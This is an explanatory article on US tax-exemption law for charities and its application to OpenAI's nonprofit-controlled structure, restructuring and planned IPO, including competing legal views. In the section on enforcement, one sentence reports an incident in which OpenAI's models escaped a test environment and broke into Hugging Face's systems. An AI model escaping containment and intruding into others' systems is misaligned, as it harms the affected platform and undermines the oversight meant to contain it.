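# Federal Tax-Exemption Law and Charity-Controlled AI Labs

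## How a charity comes to own a commercial AI lab

Under United States federal tax-exemption law, charities, universities, research institutes and similar organizations pay no federal income tax. The law matters to artificial intelligence mainly because of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A charity founded in 2015 controls OpenAI's business, while Microsoft, other investors and staff hold most of the shares. A hybrid AI lab is a developer like this, in which a tax-exempt charity owns or controls a business with private investors.

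Federal law allows a charity to own a company. But a charity keeps its tax exemption only if it serves the public, while investors buy into a company to make money. Tax law addresses this conflict by limiting who may benefit from the charity and penalizing breaches of those limits.

### What exemption gives and what it costs

Section 501 of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, lists the kinds of organizations that owe no income tax. Charities fall under section 501(c)(3), which covers bodies "organized and operated exclusively" for religious, charitable, scientific, educational and a few other purposes.

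The status has two main benefits. Donors may deduct their gifts from their taxable income, within limits, and the charity pays no tax on most of what it earns, including investment gains. For a charity with a large stake in a fast-growing company, the exemption is worth far more than the deduction. A taxable corporation that sold $10 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing would owe about $2.1 billion at the 21% federal corporate rate, while a public charity would ordinarily owe nothing.

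In return, the charity must pass two tests. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, applies them under its regulation *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019).

Under the organizational test, a charity's founding documents (its articles) must limit it to exempt purposes and must not expressly empower it to do other things, except as an insubstantial part of its activities. An organization whose articles state broader purposes fails the test even if everything it has done was charitable. An organization also fails if its articles authorize it to run a manufacturing business, even if they also declare a charitable aim.

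The same test includes a dissolution rule, which requires a charity to dedicate its assets permanently to exempt purposes. If the charity closes, its remaining assets must go to another exempt purpose or to a government for public use, never to members or shareholders. According to the IRS's plain-language guide *Organizational test*, a charity can sometimes rely on state law to meet this requirement, but a clause in its own documents speeds up the application. If the clause names a recipient, that recipient must be a section 501(c)(3) organization when it receives the assets. A charity may sell its software for shares, or its shares for cash, but whatever it receives must still be used for the charitable purpose, so the price determines how much remains for that purpose.

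The operational test concerns a charity's conduct, and it is looser than the statute's word "exclusively" suggests. Under the IRS regulation, a charity passes if it engages "primarily" in activities that accomplish its exempt purpose, and fails if more than an insubstantial part of its activities does not further that purpose. The regulation sets no percentage for "insubstantial". A charity also fails if any of its net earnings go to a "private shareholder or individual", which includes anyone with a personal stake in the organization, even if they hold no shares. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's work, and a charity may not take any part in election campaigns.

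Finally, the charity must serve a public interest, not a private one. One example in the regulation is an art museum that shows work by promising local artists, under a board with no ties to them. Every piece is for sale, with 90% of the price going to the artist and 10% to the museum to cover its costs. The museum promotes the arts and nobody who runs it profits, but it does not qualify for exemption because the payments to the artists are more than incidental to its public work.

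The museum example depends on the difference between private inurement and private benefit. Private inurement occurs when a charity's earnings go to its insiders, such as founders, directors and officers, and section 501(c)(3) forbids it in any amount. Private benefit is any benefit to private persons, insiders or not, which a charity may provide only as an incidental result of serving its public purpose.

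Section 501(c)(3) organizations are also classed as either public charities or private foundations. A public charity is not subject to the private foundation rules, usually because it has broad public support. An organization that fails the public charity tests is a private foundation and faces stricter rules, including a required yearly payout of roughly 5% of its investment assets, a near-total ban on deals with insiders and a limit on how much of a business it may own.

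The tax scholar Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that, despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity rather than a private foundation. For 2024, the nonprofit filed its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* on the form for exempt organizations other than private foundations.

### What happens when a charity breaks the rules

A charity that regularly runs a business with no substantial relation to its exempt purpose pays unrelated business income tax (UBIT) on the profits. This tax is the mildest consequence of running such a business, and it is not strictly a punishment. Section 501(b) of the *Internal Revenue Code* keeps the charity exempt while it pays, so the tax is the only consequence of a modest sideline.

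The next sanction is a penalty tax on individuals. A disqualified person, meaning someone able to exercise substantial influence over the charity, owes a tax on the excess if they receive more from the charity than they give in return. Managers who knowingly approved the deal may also owe a tax. Before Congress added these taxes for public charities in 1996, the IRS could do little about an executive's self-enrichment short of revoking the charity's exemption. Private foundations have had their own, broader set of penalty taxes since 1969.

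Revocation is the harshest sanction. The organization loses its exemption and pays tax like any other corporation, and donors can no longer deduct their gifts. Its assets still cannot be put to private use, because state charity law continues to bind them. In a hybrid AI lab, the commercial company is normally a taxable corporation already, so revocation would not change its tax bill. The loss would fall on the charity, which would have less to spend on its mission.

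### OpenAI, from research charity to parent company

A charity can take gifts, borrow, and charge for what it makes, but it cannot sell shares in itself, because a share is a claim on earnings and section 501(c)(3) forbids passing net earnings to private shareholders. A charity that needs more capital than donors and lenders will supply therefore has to put the work into a separate company and sell interests in that company, as OpenAI did.

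OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI means roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. In 2016 the IRS recognized the nonprofit as a section 501(c)(3) organization, which changed its tax position but not its structure.

```
2015-2016

      Donors
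        |
        |  gifts (tax-deductible)
        v
   OpenAI, Inc.
   nonprofit; section 501(c)(3)
   status recognized in 2016
        |
        v
   AI research
```

An organization applying for exemption must describe its proposed activities to the IRS in detail. The IRS therefore evaluated the plans of a research charity, three years before the charity controlled any company with investors. A charity that later changes its activities does not have to reapply. It reports the change on Form 990, its public annual return, and the IRS may or may not look into it.

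In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, at first a limited partnership, to pay for larger research and deployment efforts. Investors and staff in this "capped-profit" company could earn returns up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in (100 times for the first investors), and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

```
2019-2025

   OpenAI, Inc.                  Microsoft, other
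   section 501(c)(3) charity     investors, staff
        |                              |
        |  control, and all            |  money and work, for
        |  returns above the caps      |  returns up to the caps
        v                              v
   +-----------------------------------------+
   |         Capped-profit company           |
   |      (research, products, sales)        |
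   +-----------------------------------------+
```

The charity's expenses immediately fell by about 94%, from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, Fortune (2026) reported from its public tax filings. Its research continued at the company. From then on, the charity contributed to its mission mainly by controlling a business, an unusual position for an organization whose exemption depends on its activities. Meanwhile, the company took in outside investment. Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion by 2025 and reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of the company's profits, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

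Those claims made the company hard to reorganize, and the caps limited new investors' potential returns. OpenAI considered ending the nonprofit's control, which prompted nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups to form a coalition, EyesOnOpenAI. OpenAI dropped the idea in May 2025, and in September it reached a provisional agreement with Microsoft on the terms of a different restructuring.

OpenAI completed that change on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In the restructuring, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Public benefit status comes from state corporate law and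 carries no federal tax exemption.

```
28 October 2025

   OpenAI Foundation     Microsoft      Staff, former staff
   section 501(c)(3)                    and other investors
   charity
        |                    |                  |
        |  26%, a warrant    |  about 27%       |  47%
        |  and the right to  |                  |
        |  name directors    |                  |
        v                    v                  v
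   +--------------------------------------------------+
   |                OpenAI Group PBC                  |
   |        taxable public benefit corporation        |
   +--------------------------------------------------+
```

The restructuring removed the profit caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that every holder now has ordinary equity that rises in proportion to the company's value. The Foundation gave up its claim on everything above the caps in exchange for a fixed share of the whole company. Whether it got a fair price is still disputed.

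In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), chair of the OpenAI board, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and committed the Foundation to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protection against AI's risks. The stake is 26%, which implies that the company is worth about $500 billion. The Decoder's figure of around $135 billion for Microsoft's 27% stake implies the same value.

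The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares later. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive these shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the number of shares grows the further the price exceeds that level. The Foundation's control comes from special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors, and does not depend on its shares or the warrant.

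OpenAI's nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By 31 December, its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of that, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The total made the nonprofit the largest charity in the country by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University. The Foundation already held a potentially valuable interest in the capped-profit company, and the increase came from the restructuring, which turned that interest into shares with a price, rather than from donations. Nearly all of the new wealth is still stock in one company, and the Foundation can spend it only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

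### The position in late 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race* put the company's valuation at $852 billion. A 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion at that valuation, minus any dilution from newer share issues.

The offering has since been delayed. In September, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and pointed to 2027. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told a conference in Napa, California, on 4 November that OpenAI expects to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

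```
Late 2026

   OpenAI Foundation     Microsoft, staff,     Public shareholders
   section 501(c)(3)     other investors       (2027 at the
   charity                                     earliest)
        |                      |                      :
        |  ordinary shares,    |  ordinary            :  ordinary
        |  warrant, Class N    |  shares              :  shares
        |  share (control)     |                      :
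        v                      v                      v
   +-----------------------------------------------------+
   |                  OpenAI Group PBC                   |
   +-----------------------------------------------------+
```

Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two leaders of EyesOnOpenAI, argue in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that buyers of those shares need a warning. The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special Class N share, separate from its 26% stake, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose OpenAI's board. The Foundation's own directors must put the charitable mission ahead of the share price. Aguilar and Bracy also report that the California attorney general's office, which attached binding conditions to its approval of the restructuring, has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

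Campaigners are pressing the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's public offering or impose conditions on it. Their claim that OpenAI is the first section 501(c)(3) charity to take a company it controls public looks too strong. The Hershey chocolate company listed its shares in 1927, when a charitable trust for a school already controlled it, which is at least a near precedent. A listing would bring in many more private owners, but it would not by itself alter the Foundation's tax exemption or the conditions attached to it.

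### Which other AI organizations the rules reach

The rules apply to any section 501(c)(3) organization, whatever technology it works on. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, wholly owns the Mozilla Corporation, the taxable company that makes the Firefox browser. In 2023 the foundation also launched Mozilla.ai, a start-up for open-source AI, with a commitment of $30 million. Because the Mozilla Corporation has no outside shareholders, it raises fewer questions about investors' profits than OpenAI does. A nonprofit research group that spins out a company and keeps a stake in it, or licenses its work to it, must also satisfy both tests, and the group's exemption does not extend to the company. Even a business that gives all its profits to a charity is itself taxable if its main purpose is to trade for profit.

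Most large AI developers fall outside these rules. Aguilar and Bracy name Microsoft, Google and Anthropic as competitors with no charitable shareholder in control of their boards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a taxable company with no exempt parent, so the IRS would have no exemption to revoke if its directors neglected its stated public purpose. It is the easiest of the three to mistake for a charity-controlled lab because it too is a public benefit corporation and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of its directors.

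## Three views of whether tax law holds an AI charity to its mission

OpenAI's nonprofit has kept its tax exemption through every change in its structure since 2016. Lawyers, scholars and campaigners explain this in three ways. Some say that OpenAI obeyed the law and that doing so made the venture more public-spirited. Others say that OpenAI broke the law without being penalized. A smaller group says that compliance proves little because tax law requires much less than people suppose.

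### The law works

The case for the law starts from the cost of AI research. As a charity, OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against its restructuring. The computing it needed soon cost more than that. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent on 15 May to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The lawyers argued that gifts could never cover such costs, and that without investors OpenAI would have fallen behind companies with no charitable mission. On this reasoning, private investment serves the mission, and a law that forbade it would have left AGI to businesses that answer only to shareholders.

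The lawyers were replying to a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, who had told Bonta that OpenAI was violating its tax-exempt status. They answered that charge in a single paragraph. They wrote that the nonprofit had always operated for its charitable purpose and that benefits to staff and investors do not by themselves amount to private inurement. They saw "nothing unusual or improper" in a charity pursuing its mission through a company it controls, and cited as precedent the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary earns revenue and has partnered with Google and Yahoo.

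The general statement of law, that a charity may own a business and outsiders may gain from what it does, is right. The Mozilla precedent is weaker because Google and Yahoo made search deals with Mozilla but neither became a shareholder. It therefore gives little guidance on how much of a venture's profit a charity may let investors take.

Three specialists in nonprofit law provided independent support in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024). They wrote soon after OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days, after almost all the employees threatened to quit. They examined whether OpenAI's structure met the legal requirements for a charity, and found that it appeared to be "painstakingly structured" to protect the nonprofit's tax exemption.

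OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned a small management company, which was the general partner of the for-profit partnership. The company also managed the operating business beneath the partnership, in which Microsoft had a stake. The nonprofit's board could therefore govern both businesses, however small the nonprofit's share of their profits. According to OpenAI's Form 990, the partnership agreement put exempt purposes ahead of maximizing profit for the other participants. It also barred activities that would endanger the exemption and required contracts with the nonprofit to be on arm's-length terms or better.

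Those terms echo an IRS ruling on joint ventures between charities and businesses. Aprill and colleagues noted that OpenAI followed the ruling's guidance even though the ruling didn't cover its structure. They judged that the design avoided several of the most common grounds for revoking a charity's exemption, such as too much unrelated business income or too much private benefit. They had to rely on what OpenAI said about the agreements in its tax returns and on its website.

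The operating company warned investors in its agreement that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. It advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors in an ordinary start-up do not accept terms like these. Founders who promise to put a mission first can drop the promise when a large investor objects. A charity that could lose its exemption has a reason to write the promise into contracts, and it can point to that risk when an investor wants the promise taken out. In this way, tax law might improve a hybrid AI lab as well as permit it.

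It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to tax law. OpenAI's founders said they wanted the mission to come first, and they went further than the joint venture ruling required. They might have written similar terms even without a tax exemption to protect.

Several other lawyers accept that such structures can be lawful. Jesse Finfrock, who teaches social enterprise law at the University of California, Berkeley, described the rules in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* (2024). The charity must receive at least fair market value for whatever it gives the company, including intellectual property, which is notoriously hard to price. It may pay the people who control it no more than a reasonable amount. Finfrock also recommended that the charity and the company have separate lawyers and that both have disinterested directors. He called the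 rules a "dense thicket" of risk, but thought that founders with good advice could manage it.

Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told Fortune (2024) that the pursuit of profit and a charitable mission can coexist as long as the mission takes precedence. He thought this was probably one reason nobody had heard of an IRS challenge. Professors Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard also saw no legal problem with the structure when they testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. The account of the professors' testimony comes from a Townhall column (2026) that disagreed with them.

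The study by Aprill and colleagues is the most careful defense of the structure, but it supports OpenAI's present position less than it may seem to. They were writing about entities that OpenAI reorganized 21 months later, in its 2025 restructuring. They praised the design but doubted that anyone would make it work. They warned that the best structure is "for naught" unless the directors do their duty. Altman seemed to have gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge. State and federal regulators had depleted budgets, and the ousted directors probably did not want a fight. Fortune (2024) reported that by October 2024 some nonprofit tax experts believed OpenAI had reached or exceeded the limits of its structure.

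### The law is sound, but nobody enforces it

OpenAI's critics quote the same article in *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the document that OpenAI's lawyers were answering. The petition came from the groups behind the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which had more than 60 member organizations by January 2026, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The petitioners repeated the phrase "painstakingly structured" and conceded that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable", but argued that this was only because it put the nonprofit's board in clear control of the company.

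In November 2023 the board tried to use that control and failed. In the petitioners' view, people with a financial interest in the company reversed the board's decision and forced out the directors who had made it. If the exemption depends on control, and control fails the first time it matters, then the charity complied only on paper. The petitioners called OpenAI "clearly in violation of its federal tax-exempt status". They added that so many others would be paid before the nonprofit that it could expect no profits for years. They also feared that other founders might start out as charities to gain the advantages and then collect the rewards themselves.

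OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that there was "zero support" for the idea that staff had backed Altman in 2023 for money. They also said the board had emerged stronger, with five new independent directors and a tighter policy on conflicts of interest. In Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, an anonymous former employee who had signed the staff letter for Altman disputed the lawyers' claim about staff motives. The former employee said that staff were in the middle of selling shares at the time and that people had millions of dollars at stake. One person's account can't establish the motives of several hundred people, but the share sale gave staff a strong financial reason to want Altman back, even if they also had other reasons.

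Even if the critics have the facts right, a tax violation does not automatically follow. The board never lost its legal powers, and it used them to reinstate Altman. Whether the board's weakness in practice amounts to a loss of control depends on the joint venture rulings.

In July 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, filed an IRS complaint accusing OpenAI of abandoning key nonprofit safeguards and tolerating conflicts of interest, according to The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025). The alleged conflicts included Altman's and other directors' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI. The group argued more broadly, according to TipRanks' *OpenAI Hit With IRS Complaint Over Alleged Tax Violations*, that the nonprofit now protects a company worth $300 billion from scrutiny while its executives profit. On this view, Congress doesn't need to write new rules because existing ones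 already forbid what OpenAI is doing, and the IRS only has to apply them.

These are allegations, and a director's outside investment is not in itself private inurement. The complaint would need to show that particular deals caused the charity a loss or paid insiders out of its assets.

Only the IRS can decide this question. When California refused Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf, it left questions about OpenAI's tax status to the IRS, as OpenAI's lawyers noted. Anyone may send the IRS a complaint about a charity, but taxpayer confidentiality rules generally prevent the agency from telling the complainant what it did in response.

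In the Smith School of Business's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Puts Nonprofit Law in Spotlight* (2026), Samuel Handwerger of the University of Maryland expected Musk's lawsuit to depend on "old, sleepy rules" about who may profit from a charity. The jury instead ruled on when Musk had filed his claim, according to the Townhall column. The column concluded that the federal government should take up the matter, because the IRS does not need an injured plaintiff and the public had paid for OpenAI's mission through forgone taxes.

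The public has probably not paid very much so far. If every donor had deducted every gift at the top income tax rate, the $130.5 million in donations would have cost the Treasury roughly $50 million. The larger subsidy is still to come, because a taxable corporation that sold the nonprofit's interests in the company at their late-2025 value could owe about $35 billion in tax. The public therefore has a much bigger stake in the Foundation's future conduct than it had in the research charity of 2016.

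The Not for Private Gain letters give the fullest account of what enforcement would protect. The first went to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton, and Samuel Brunson, a tax scholar at Loyola University Chicago. They pointed out that building AGI is only one means to OpenAI's charitable purpose, so a better position in the race to build it cannot justify giving up the safeguards.

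Not for Private Gain also argued that no sale price could make up for the loss of control. The group asked the attorneys general to imagine that a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology had sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spent the proceeds on other good causes. Even if the price were fair and the causes admirable, the nonprofit would have given up the one thing that let it pursue its purpose.

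OpenAI then announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Not for Private Gain (2025) argued in May that the power to choose directors was not enough. The nonprofit could fire directors who favored profit, but their replacements would have the same duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests and might feel bound to make the same choice. It therefore called for a corporate charter that ranked the mission first.

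It partly succeeded. Not for Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general secured. The most important one requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees those decisions and can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance.

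In the same September 2026 update, the group doubted that this oversight was strong enough. It knew of no staff whose job was to help the nonprofit supervise the company. It also pointed to an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard of the earlier warning signs.

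The letters rely on state charity law and contain no claim that OpenAI broke federal tax law. They reflect the critics' view that good safeguards fail when nobody insists on them, but they also complicate it. The consequences OpenAI has faced came from two state attorneys general. The strongest federal sanction, revoking the tax exemption, would fall on the charity, so the IRS might harm the mission more by punishing a breach than by ignoring it.

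### Tax law is the wrong tool

Jones had told reporters that profit and mission could coexist, but reached a bleaker conclusion in a 2025 law review essay, *Public Benefit and Private Profit*. Jones accepts most of OpenAI's account of the law and assumes that its directors meant well, but argues that the problem is how little the law requires.

Charities may earn any amount of profit. Jones observes that Harvard would not be exempt if astronomical profit were a problem. Since a 1998 IRS ruling, a charity may also share profits with investors through a venture that it controls. Insiders must not take the charity's earnings, and charitable managers must keep control of any venture that pays investors. If both conditions hold, the law presumes that the charity has succeeded. Nobody has to ask whether the venture did more for the public than an ordinary company would have. Jones doubts that OpenAI's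 venture did, because any technology company wants to distribute its product widely and avoid harming its customers.

Jones is also unimpressed by the profit caps. Microsoft invested $13 billion, so a cap of 100 times that sum would have let it take $1.3 trillion, a limit Jones calls "theoretical, at best". The figure is probably too high, because 100 times was the cap for the first investors and Aprill and colleagues report that later ones faced lower caps. But even a cap of ten times would have allowed Microsoft $130 billion. OpenAI also chose the caps itself, since no tax rule sets a multiple.

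Jones and the petitioners read the events of November 2023 in much the same way. The charity had legal control, but Microsoft had stronger economic control. The petitioners see this as a breach that the authorities should punish, while Jones sees it as something that can happen when a charity satisfies the legal test. A successful prosecution would not change the incentives of investors and staff, and the next charity could draft its documents just as well and lose control in the same way.

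Investors then asked OpenAI to remove both the caps and the charity's governance. OpenAI's lawyers confirmed this pressure in their letter to Bonta, writing that many potential investors had declined to take part and that those who did invest had attached conditions. Obsolete pointed out that Bloomberg had described one of those funding rounds as oversubscribed, so the lawyers may have overstated the difficulty. But SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, did attach such a condition. It could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion commitment if the restructuring did not go ahead.

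Jones concludes that investors will not tolerate even a limit they are unlikely to reach. Another explanation is that some investors think AGI could be worth many trillions of dollars, which gives them good reason to care about a cap that would bind only in that case. The cap would then be a real restraint, and Not for Private Gain treated it as one, warning that removing it could shift a massive amount of wealth from the public to shareholders. Jones's essay is weakest on this point, because if the caps were meaningless, the public lost nothing when they were removed.

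Part of Jones's argument is also out of date. Jones expected the charity to give up its exemption and become a public benefit corporation. Instead, the nonprofit kept its exemption and the right to choose the company's directors, and only the business changed its form. Investors rejected the caps but accepted a charity in control. They may not have thought they were conceding much. SoftBank's finance chief said of the revised plan that "nothing has really changed", according to Obsolete.

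The removal of the caps is still strong evidence for Jones's view. If Aprill is right that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, the exemption never depended on the caps, and many people mistook a promise that OpenAI could withdraw for a legal safeguard. Critics who think the law is not enforced can reply that the IRS has not publicly examined the new structure, so the exemption may have survived only because nobody has tested it.

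### An exempt charity can change its mission

A simpler reason to doubt that tax law holds a charity to its mission is that the law lets the charity change it. The IRS can make sure that the nonprofit's interests stay devoted to a valid exempt purpose. But Aprill and colleagues explain that federal tax law generally does not require this to be the precise purpose in the charity's founding documents. A charity must operate in line with its stated purposes, but it may restate them and notify the IRS of the change on Form 990.

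OpenAI has already changed its stated purpose and kept its exemption. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation described the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and said that the corporation would seek to make the technology open source "when applicable". By April 2020, amended articles gave the purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and no longer included the open-source commitment. *Petition for Attorney General Action* called the amendment an illegal diversion of charitable assets, but it relied on charitable trust law, which can tie gifts to the purposes for which donors gave them.

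The federal approach makes sense for most charities. The March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after vaccines brought the disease under control, and few people would wish the IRS had stopped it. A hybrid AI lab is different because its particular purpose is supposed to restrain its business. A charity whose purpose is safe AGI has a reason to delay a profitable product that might be dangerous, but if it switches its focus to medical research, it has a reason to release the product and spend the dividends on laboratories.

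Tax law therefore addresses only one of the two forms that mission drift at an AI charity can take. It forbids a charity to shift from public benefit to private profit, but it does not stop one from moving from AI safety to another charitable cause. Someone who mainly fears that OpenAI will neglect safety gets little help from the tax code as long as the Foundation uses its money for something charitable. The same would be true for the nonprofit that sold the Manhattan Project. Aprill and colleagues note that, subject to state law, OpenAI's nonprofit could sell its assets at fair market value and give the proceeds to another section 501(c)(3) organization. State law can be stricter, and Delaware courts have treated a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes.

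*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, makes a similar argument about corporate law. It contends that corporate governance tools have failed to prevent "amoral drift" at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and will keep failing. The main threat may come from the surrounding technology industry more than from traditional shareholders. If Anthropic, which has no tax exemption to lose, drifts the same way as OpenAI, the exemption cannot be making much difference. But the prediction of continued failure goes further than the evidence. The delays that Kolter described are small successes for a governance tool that exists because a charity controls OpenAI.

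Jones does not want to give up on mixing profit with public benefit. Ordinary civil and criminal law sets only a minimum standard of conduct, and Jones thinks it is still worth trying to get more than that from investors, even if the attempt rests on little more than faith. Aprill has concerns about some of the current rules for both public charities and private foundations.

### Where the views part

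OpenAI's continued exemption cannot decide between the three views, because each has an explanation for it. They make different claims on ten narrower questions:

- Does building and selling AI accomplish a charitable purpose, or does it only raise money for one?
- Does the charity owe tax on what it earns from AI products, and would such a tax discourage mission drift?
- Does a charity control a company if it can replace the directors but cannot afford to lose the staff and investors?
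- At what point do investors' returns become too large to count as incidental to a public benefit?
- Do OpenAI's directors and executives share in the charity's earnings through their pay, their equity or their outside investments?
- Can penalty taxes on individuals correct such gains without harming the charity itself?
- Is the OpenAI Foundation rightly a public charity, and would the private foundation rules hold it more firmly to its purpose?
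- Were the shares and the warrant that the nonprofit received in 2025 worth as much as the rights it gave up?
- Do the nonprofit's Form 990 filings tell outsiders enough to judge whether it obeys the rules?
- Does the IRS examine large charities often enough for its silence about OpenAI to mean anything?

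## Whether developing and selling AI counts as an exempt purpose

OpenAI has given two reasons for a charity to be in the AI business. In 2024, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that making products people can use, many of them free, is the best way to accomplish its mission, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) emphasized that with the nonprofit in charge, funding for charitable work would keep pace with the company's revenues and profits.

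An IRS regulation lets a charity run a business as a substantial part of its activities if the business furthers its exempt purpose. Under the tax code, neither the charity's need for income nor the good it does with the profits makes a business related to that purpose, so a charity that sells shoes to pay for cancer research is running an unrelated business. To justify its products, an AI charity has to show that building or selling them furthers its exempt purpose, apart from the money they raise.

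Scientific research is the obvious category, but OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation lists "charitable and/or educational" purposes but not scientific ones. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, which enclosed the certificate, describes a scientific research organization. The inconsistency probably doesn't matter, because the IRS grants exemption for any qualifying purpose, whichever one the applicant claimed, and the legal meaning of "charitable" includes the advancement of science.

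### The test for scientific research

Treas. Reg. 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5) sets three conditions for scientific charities but does not define science. The IRS concedes in its *Audit Technique Guide* that the term has no easy definition.

The work must first further a scientific purpose. The research may be basic or applied, so an AI lab can meet this requirement even if its findings have practical uses.

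The work also must not be something that businesses routinely do "as an incident to commercial or industrial operations". The regulation's examples are routine testing or inspection of products and the design or construction of equipment and buildings. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS put the clinical testing of drugs for pharmaceutical companies in the same class. A revenue ruling is a published statement of the agency's position on a set of facts, and the IRS still often cites this one in its letters to software groups.

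Finally, the research must serve the public interest, which a lab can do in any of three ways. It can make its results, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulae, available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis. It can do the research for a government body. Or it can direct the research toward benefiting the public, for instance by publishing the findings, helping educate university students, looking for a cure for a disease or helping a region attract industry.

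The commercial-operations condition is awkward for AI because companies such as Google and Microsoft now do much of the leading research. Read literally, the condition could mean that a field stops being scientific as soon as industry takes it up. The court in the best-known case used a different distinction between scientific research and commercial operations.

*IIT Research Institute v. United States* (1985) concerned a nonprofit that did contract research for government agencies and industry. Some sponsors could briefly stop it from publishing proprietary information, according to Quimbee's case summary. Begovic's *Illinois Institute of Technology Research Institute v. U.S* recounts that the institute reported no unrelated business income for 1976 and the IRS insisted that it had some. The Claims Court ruled for the institute, finding that it took each project only far enough to establish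 the research principles and left its sponsors to develop the products. In 1983, a trial court had reviewed the work of a similar body, the Midwest Research Institute, project by project. It held that the income from most of the privately sponsored projects was not taxable and that the rest was, according to the appeal opinion on Justia.

On this approach, the answer for an AI lab depends on how far it carries the work from research toward a product. Inventing a new way to train a model looks like research, while building a billing system or tuning a chatbot for corporate customers looks like product development. The training run that produces a flagship model is both, and no court has had to classify one.

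### Patents, exclusive licenses and secrecy

A research charity may own what it invents, but under the regulation it does not qualify as scientific if it retains more than an insubstantial portion of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research without making them available to the public. It also does not qualify if it does research only for its creators, unless they are section 501(c)(3) organizations.

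An exclusive license normally keeps an invention from being publicly available. The regulation allows one only where exclusivity is the only practicable way to put the invention to public use, as it might be for a drug that no manufacturer would otherwise take through trials. Even then, the research must either be for a government body or be of a kind that benefits the public directly. The IRS applied the general rule in *Rev. Rul. 65-1* (1965), refusing exemption to a group that promoted new machinery for a commercial operation and could license the patents to manufacturers of its choice. OpenAI's for-profit arm would have had trouble meeting the exception. It gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3 in 2020 but kept selling other customers access to the same model, so exclusivity was evidently not the only practicable way to put the model to public use.

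Companies that sponsor research have more freedom than the charity does. Research can be in the public interest even if the sponsor ends up owning the patents, and the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) explains what the public must receive in return. The ruling describes an exempt lab that did research for private companies. The lab usually published the results promptly, or after giving the sponsor time to file for patents. Sometimes it agreed to publish nothing so the sponsor could keep a process secret, or to delay publication so the sponsor could control when competitors found out. The IRS accepted the projects published on the usual schedule as scientific research and classed the secret and deliberately delayed ones as an unrelated business.

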